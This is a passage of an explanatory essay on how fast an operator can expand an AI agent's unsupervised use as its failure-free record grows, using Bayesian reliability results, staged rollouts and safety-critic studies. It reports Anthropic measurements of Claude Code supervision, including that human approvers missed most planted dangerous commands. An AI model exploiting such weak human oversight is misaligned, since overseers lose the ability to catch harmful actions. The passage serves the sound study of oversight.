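The average gap between stated and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of that improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Other results showed a real but smaller gain. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, between 56% and 66% led to success, up from 49% before training.

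Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task to find out what the model had learned. The model had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one. In a second simulator, it did get better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps. A clean-up agent that could only recognize which tasks it would fail could learn to ask about database servers, but it would not notice that a particular run was about to go wrong.

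All of these experiments involved tasks that agents often fail. None tested whether a model can recognize the one clean-up in 10,000 that will destroy a database. Collecting enough failures to test that would be difficult because they are so rare, which also makes p difficult to estimate.

### The cost of too much caution

In the example above, an agent that waits for the upper bound to fall below 1 in 10,000 asks about 20,000 more questions than one that uses the mean, and those questions cost $100,000. If the agent acted alone from run 10,000, the chance of at least one $50,000 loss over the same period would be two-thirds under the uniform prior. A loss would also double the number of runs the agent needs, to about 20,000, so it might have to go back to asking for a while. A company that can absorb such a loss would probably do better with the mean.

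Too much caution can also make an agent worse at finding safe actions. Some reinforcement learning agents have a "safety critic", a neural network that predicts how much harm an action will eventually cause. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so the agent explores more carefully. But Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this often raises the predicted harm almost everywhere. If every action looks dangerous, the agent can't tell which ones lead to safety.

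Their alternative adds more caution where the critic is uncertain, especially if the predicted harm is also above average. They tested it in several simulated tasks, including two in which a car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Agent | Easier task: reward | Easier task: harm | Harder task: reward | Harder task: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
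| Ordinary critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertainty-based critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

On the harder task, the agent with an ordinary critic did the least harm but gave up two-thirds of the reward. The uncertainty-based critic kept all of the reward and still reduced harm by 39%. The reduction in violations of about 40% that Bethell and colleagues advertise is relative to an agent with no safety critic. Harm was slightly higher than with the conservative critic on the easier task and slightly lower on the harder one, but both differences were small relative to the variation between results. The clearer benefit was more reward for a similar amount of harm.

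An agent also needs less caution when its warning signal is better. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) considers an agent that subtracts a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty is an overseer's warning signal multiplied by a weight λ. Setting λ to B/κ is enough to prevent all harm, where B is the most any action could gain over a harmless default and κ measures how clearly the signal distinguishes harmful actions.

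Suppose cleaning a disk is worth at most $50 more than leaving it alone. If every harmful deletion scores at least 5 warning points, a weight of $10 per point is enough to cancel that gain. If harmful deletions may score only half a point, the weight has to be $100 per point. A harmless clean-up worth $20 that scores 0.3 points would go ahead at $10 per point, with a penalty of $3, but not at $100 per point, with a penalty of $30.

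This result assumes that the default action is always harmless. The clean-up agent's default is to leave the disk alone, but a full disk can stop a database from working. Suppose the disk fills up at night, no engineer will answer until morning, and waiting carries a 10% chance of an outage that costs $2,000. The expected cost of asking then rises from $5 to $205. Under the uniform prior, acting alone becomes the better choice after only about 240 clean runs. The agent has 1,000 clean runs, so it should ask during the day and act alone at night.

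## How fast may use expand as the safe record grows?

An operator who lets the clean-up agent act alone still has to decide how widely to use it. Ten times as many servers means ten times as many runs that could fail. The operator therefore needs to know both the chance that the next run will succeed and the chance that all the planned runs will.

### Forecasting many runs at once

Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next run succeeds after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by the rule of succession. If it succeeds, the record has grown by one, so the chance for the following run is (n + 2)/(n + 3). The chance that m runs all succeed is the product of m such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

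(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly 50%. The chance is about the same whenever a long record is doubled. Going from 1 million clean runs to 2 million also carries a 50% risk of at least one failure, because each run is less likely to fail but there are more of them.

Confidence therefore depends heavily on how many future demands the operator considers. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a system that has handled 4,602 demands without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure, but only a 90% chance for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000.

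The prior matters here too. With a beta prior, the chance of m more clean runs after a long record is roughly

(n / (n + m))^a

where a is the part of the prior that clean runs never change. The Jeffreys prior, with a = 0.5, puts the risk of doubling the record at 29% instead of 50%. That is still a large risk for an action whose failures are supposed to be intolerable.

### Expanding in stages

A cautious operator might allow a limited number of runs, check for failures, and then allow more. Suppose each stage may carry at most a 5% risk of any failure. Under the uniform prior, the largest permitted stage is

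m = (n + 1)/19

because (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) is then exactly 95%. After 1,000 clean runs, the operator can allow 52 more. If those go well, the next stage can have 55 runs, and later stages keep growing by about 5%.

| Stage | Clean runs so far | Runs allowed | Total risk from run 1,001 to the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 1,052 | 55 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1,226 | 64 | 22% |
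| 10 | 1,582 | 83 | 40% |
| 14 | 1,941 | 102 | 51% |

The record doubles during the fourteenth stage, when the total risk reaches 50%, the same as if the operator had allowed all 1,000 runs at once. The fractions for successive stages cancel as those for single runs do, so the total risk depends only on the record's starting and final lengths. To keep the total risk below 5%, an operator could allow only 52 more runs ever.

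Expanding in stages reduces the damage if the operator stops after a failure. If the agent cleaned 1,000 new servers in one night, it would destroy one needed file on average, with a 25% chance of destroying two or more. If the operator works in stages and stops at the end of any stage with a loss, the average falls to slightly over half a file. But this works only if someone notices the loss before the next stage begins. If owners can take twenty weeks to notice a missing file, each stage needs a twenty-week wait, and fourteen stages would take more than five years.

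A stage can also meet the 5% limit and still not be worthwhile. If a failure costs $50,000, the first stage has an expected loss of about $2,600, while skipping 52 questions at $5 each saves $260. By the rule for single actions in the previous section, the agent should still ask. The stage limit is an additional safeguard for actions that already pass that rule.

### A limit on the total risk

The uniform prior gives no probability to the possibility that the command is faultless, so it implies that the command will eventually fail if it runs for long enough. An operator with a real reason to think the command can't fail gets a different forecast. If π is the current probability that the command is faultless, and q is its failure probability if it isn't, the chance of m clean runs is

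π + (1 − π) × (1 − q)^m

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first doesn't. Total future risk can therefore never exceed 1 − π, the operator's remaining doubt. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that must handle 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no failure, one would have to show that it fails on no more than about 1 demand in 100,000, or be 90% sure that it has no relevant faults.

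They also explain why a limit on the total risk isn't enough. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault, but thinks that a faulty version might fail on 1% of flights. The total risk is at most 10%, but nearly all of it falls within the first few hundred flights, which few people would accept in a new airliner. There must also be evidence that even faulty software would probably complete its early flights without failing, and a clean test record can provide it.

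Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aircraft certification already works this way. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights before certification, whereas Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million. But a regulator at first needs only enough confidence for about six months of flights by a small fleet, not for the whole lifetime. If those flights are free of failures, they support another six months with a larger fleet. They proposed to test this account by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible and what probabilities they would assign.

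### Bootstrapping confidence

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) analyze this process mathematically in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They use "bootstrapping" to mean that a little confidence justifies a little use, and safe use then builds the confidence to justify more. Their main example is a fleet of driverless vehicles.

They assume that trials are independent, that the failure probability, p, stays the same, and that the assessor can defend a prior probability, π, that the system is faultless. The assessor states nothing else about p. Conservative Bayesian inference then assigns the remaining probability, 1 − π, to a single value of p, called q, chosen to make the forecast as bad as possible.

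Let x be the chance that a system with failure probability q would have passed all n trials so far, so that x = (1 − q)^n. If the planned future use is k times the past use, the chance of no failure in it is

[π + (1 − π) × x^(k + 1)] / [π + (1 − π) × x]

The worst case is the value of x that makes this smallest. Since n appears only inside x, the answer depends on π and k but not on the length of the record. For example, if π is 50% and the operator wants to double the record, the worst x is 0.41 and the chance of success is 83%. After 1,000 clean runs, that x corresponds to a faulty command that fails about once in 1,100 runs. The worst-case risk is 17%, about a third of the 50% risk under the uniform prior.

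Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior belief each expansion requires. The figures below apply their results to 1,000 failure-free runs of the clean-up command.

| Further runs | Belief needed for 10% risk | Belief needed for 5% risk | Belief needed for 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 200 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 500 | 52% | 72% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
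| 100,000 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An operator who started out 92% sure that the command was faultless could allow 5,000 more runs at a 5% risk. If they all went well, the record would reach 6,000 runs, and the next stage could have 30,000. The total risk across these stages never exceeds 8%, unlike under the uniform prior. The worst case for the first stage is a fault that appears once in 2,700 runs, while for the second it is a fault that appears once in 16,000. A single command can't have both failure rates, so the risk can't actually be 5% at every stage.

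As the last row shows, supporting 100 times as much use as the command has had requires almost as much confidence before the first run as the operator wants to have afterward. The record helps most with modest expansions. To double use at a 5% risk, the operator needs 82% confidence before the first run instead of 95%.

### How quickly a fleet can grow

The multiple k applies to the amount of use, but managers plan in months and years. If the fleet stays the same size, use is proportional to time, so with k = 5, two months of safe operation support the next ten. A growing fleet completes the same amount of use in less than ten months.

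Suppose vehicles enter service at a constant rate. Total use then grows with the square of time, because both the number of vehicles and their time in service increase. For total use to reach k + 1 times its present level, the time since launch has to grow by a factor of √(k + 1). After t months, the period that the record supports is therefore

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, that is 1.45 times the period already completed, so one safe year supports about seventeen more months. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it stays constant. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

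A sudden start to production has a larger effect. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month. The pilot could have supported ten more years of the same small fleet, but only about ten months of the growing one. Adding 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that keeps the supported period above fifteen months. The operator of the clean-up agent could use the same calculation to decide how many servers to add each month.

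They also consider test cars on public roads, where nobody could be very sure that the software is faultless. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometers, and accepts a 10% risk of an accident during testing. If each car drives 10,000 kilometers a month, cars with that accident rate would have only about a 1% chance of an accident in 100 car-months. Over those 100 car-months, the developer can treat the car as if it might be faultless, which gives k = 3. One car can drive in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months then support another 39, which nine cars would complete in just over four months.

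### Where bootstrapping stops working

Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles that do simple, well-understood jobs in controlled places such as mines and factories. Those vehicles seldom change, and a simple safety monitor might justify a high probability that they have no dangerous fault. For cars sold to the public, they recommend the method only for early use, because developers update the software often and roads are too complex for anyone to assign much probability to a car having no dangerous fault.

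The developer can instead state a low but nonzero limit on the failure rate, as in the example of the test cars, but this works only while future use is short enough for failures at that limit to be negligible. After that, further clean use can't lower the worst-case failure rate below the limit. The developer then needs other evidence, such as much more simulated driving, to justify a stricter limit or more confidence in the current one.

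A small trial may also miss conditions that occur in wider use. One test car can't visit every region where the fleet will drive, and a summer of safe driving is little evidence of safety in winter. A record of 1,000 clean runs on web servers is weak support for 5,000 runs on database servers, regardless of how large an expansion k allows.

Even an acceptably safe system will eventually fail if people use it enough. If p is exactly at a limit of one in 100 million, there is a 10% chance of a failure within about 10 million trials and a 50% chance within about 70 million. After many failures, people can estimate p by counting them. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers the time before the first failure but not the period when there have been only a few failures, too few for a reliable count-based estimate.

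### How users loosen supervision of a coding agent

Many people already give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%, according to Blockchain News.

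Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Experienced users seem to have partly switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic interpreted the gradual change as a sign of growing trust, but added that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked (reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

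A record of 750 sessions without a serious failure is weak grounds for switching approval off permanently. Under the uniform prior used above, the risk of at least one serious failure reaches 5% after 39 more sessions, and the odds of completing another 750 without one are about even. The longest turns lengthened smoothly as new models came out, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. If growing trust was the reason, users carried that trust from one model to the next, which is justified only if they had reason to think that no update made the model less safe.

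A user can expand use faster if they also have a reason, beyond the safe record, to believe that serious damage is impossible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools and can limit the total risk of the damage it blocks. It also describes a setting that turns off all permission prompts, but this gives the user no evidence of safety beyond the record.

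Keeping the prompts may not help much either, because people who see many of them stop paying attention. Anthropic tested this by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

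Suppose that the clean-up agent's 1,000 runs took place under approval this weak, and that real dangerous commands are as easy to catch as the planted ones. Auto mode would then let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the human did. At a 5% risk, the operator could allow about 400 more runs instead of 52. To allow that many based on experience alone, the operator would need nearly 7,000 further clean runs.

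Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, so new users on those plans start with looser supervision before they have any record. The test supports this default better than a user's own clean sessions would, because it measured how often each safeguard failed. But Anthropic was testing its own product. The planted commands were also obvious, so the result doesn't show how often auto mode would miss a command that looks harmless, such as one that deletes a "temp" folder.

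### After a failure and a repair

When an agent fails, the usual response is to repair it and start a new count. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier clean runs. In their reactor example, the system needed 4,602 clean demands for 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. If it fails on demand 1,000, keeping the whole record means it needs another 5,635 clean demands after the repair, about 1,000 more than a fresh start would require. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more. Restarting is too lenient whenever the failure comes before demand 2,033.

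Whether restarting the count after a failure is strict enough depends on what the operator wants to know. If the goal is 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failures, figures from Salako and Muhammad imply that restarting is always too lenient under the uniform prior. Even a failure as late as demand 4,602 calls for 4,627 further clean demands, 25 more than restarting requires. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, restarting falls short by about 3,600 demands. Under one of their more cautious, partly specified priors, restarting is too lenient only if the failure comes within roughly the first 5,500 of 46,861 planned demands.

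These calculations assume that the repair did not change how safe the system is. That assumption is cautious if the repair worked, but not if it introduced a new fault, a possibility Littlewood and Wright leave out.

Suppose the clean-up command destroys a needed file on run 1,001 and an engineer repairs the command. If the operator keeps the full record, the next stage at a 5% risk falls from 52 runs to 26. If the operator restarts the record, the command needs 18 supervised clean runs before it can run once alone. Restarting is stricter for almost 1,000 clean runs after the repair, then more lenient. If the failure had come on run 100, the switch would come after about 100 clean runs. A cautious operator can calculate both allowances and use the smaller, which limits use while the repair is unproven and still takes the failure into account later.

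An operator who based the stages on a belief that the command was faultless has more to reconsider. One failure reduces that belief to zero, and if the operator has stated nothing else about p, the worst-case chance of failure rises to 100%. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless system once it fails. The operator can show that the failure had another cause, or treat the repaired command as a new one that needs its own argument. If the operator had been 92% sure because file permissions were supposed to confine the command to a scratch folder, they first need to find out how it deleted a file outside that folder.
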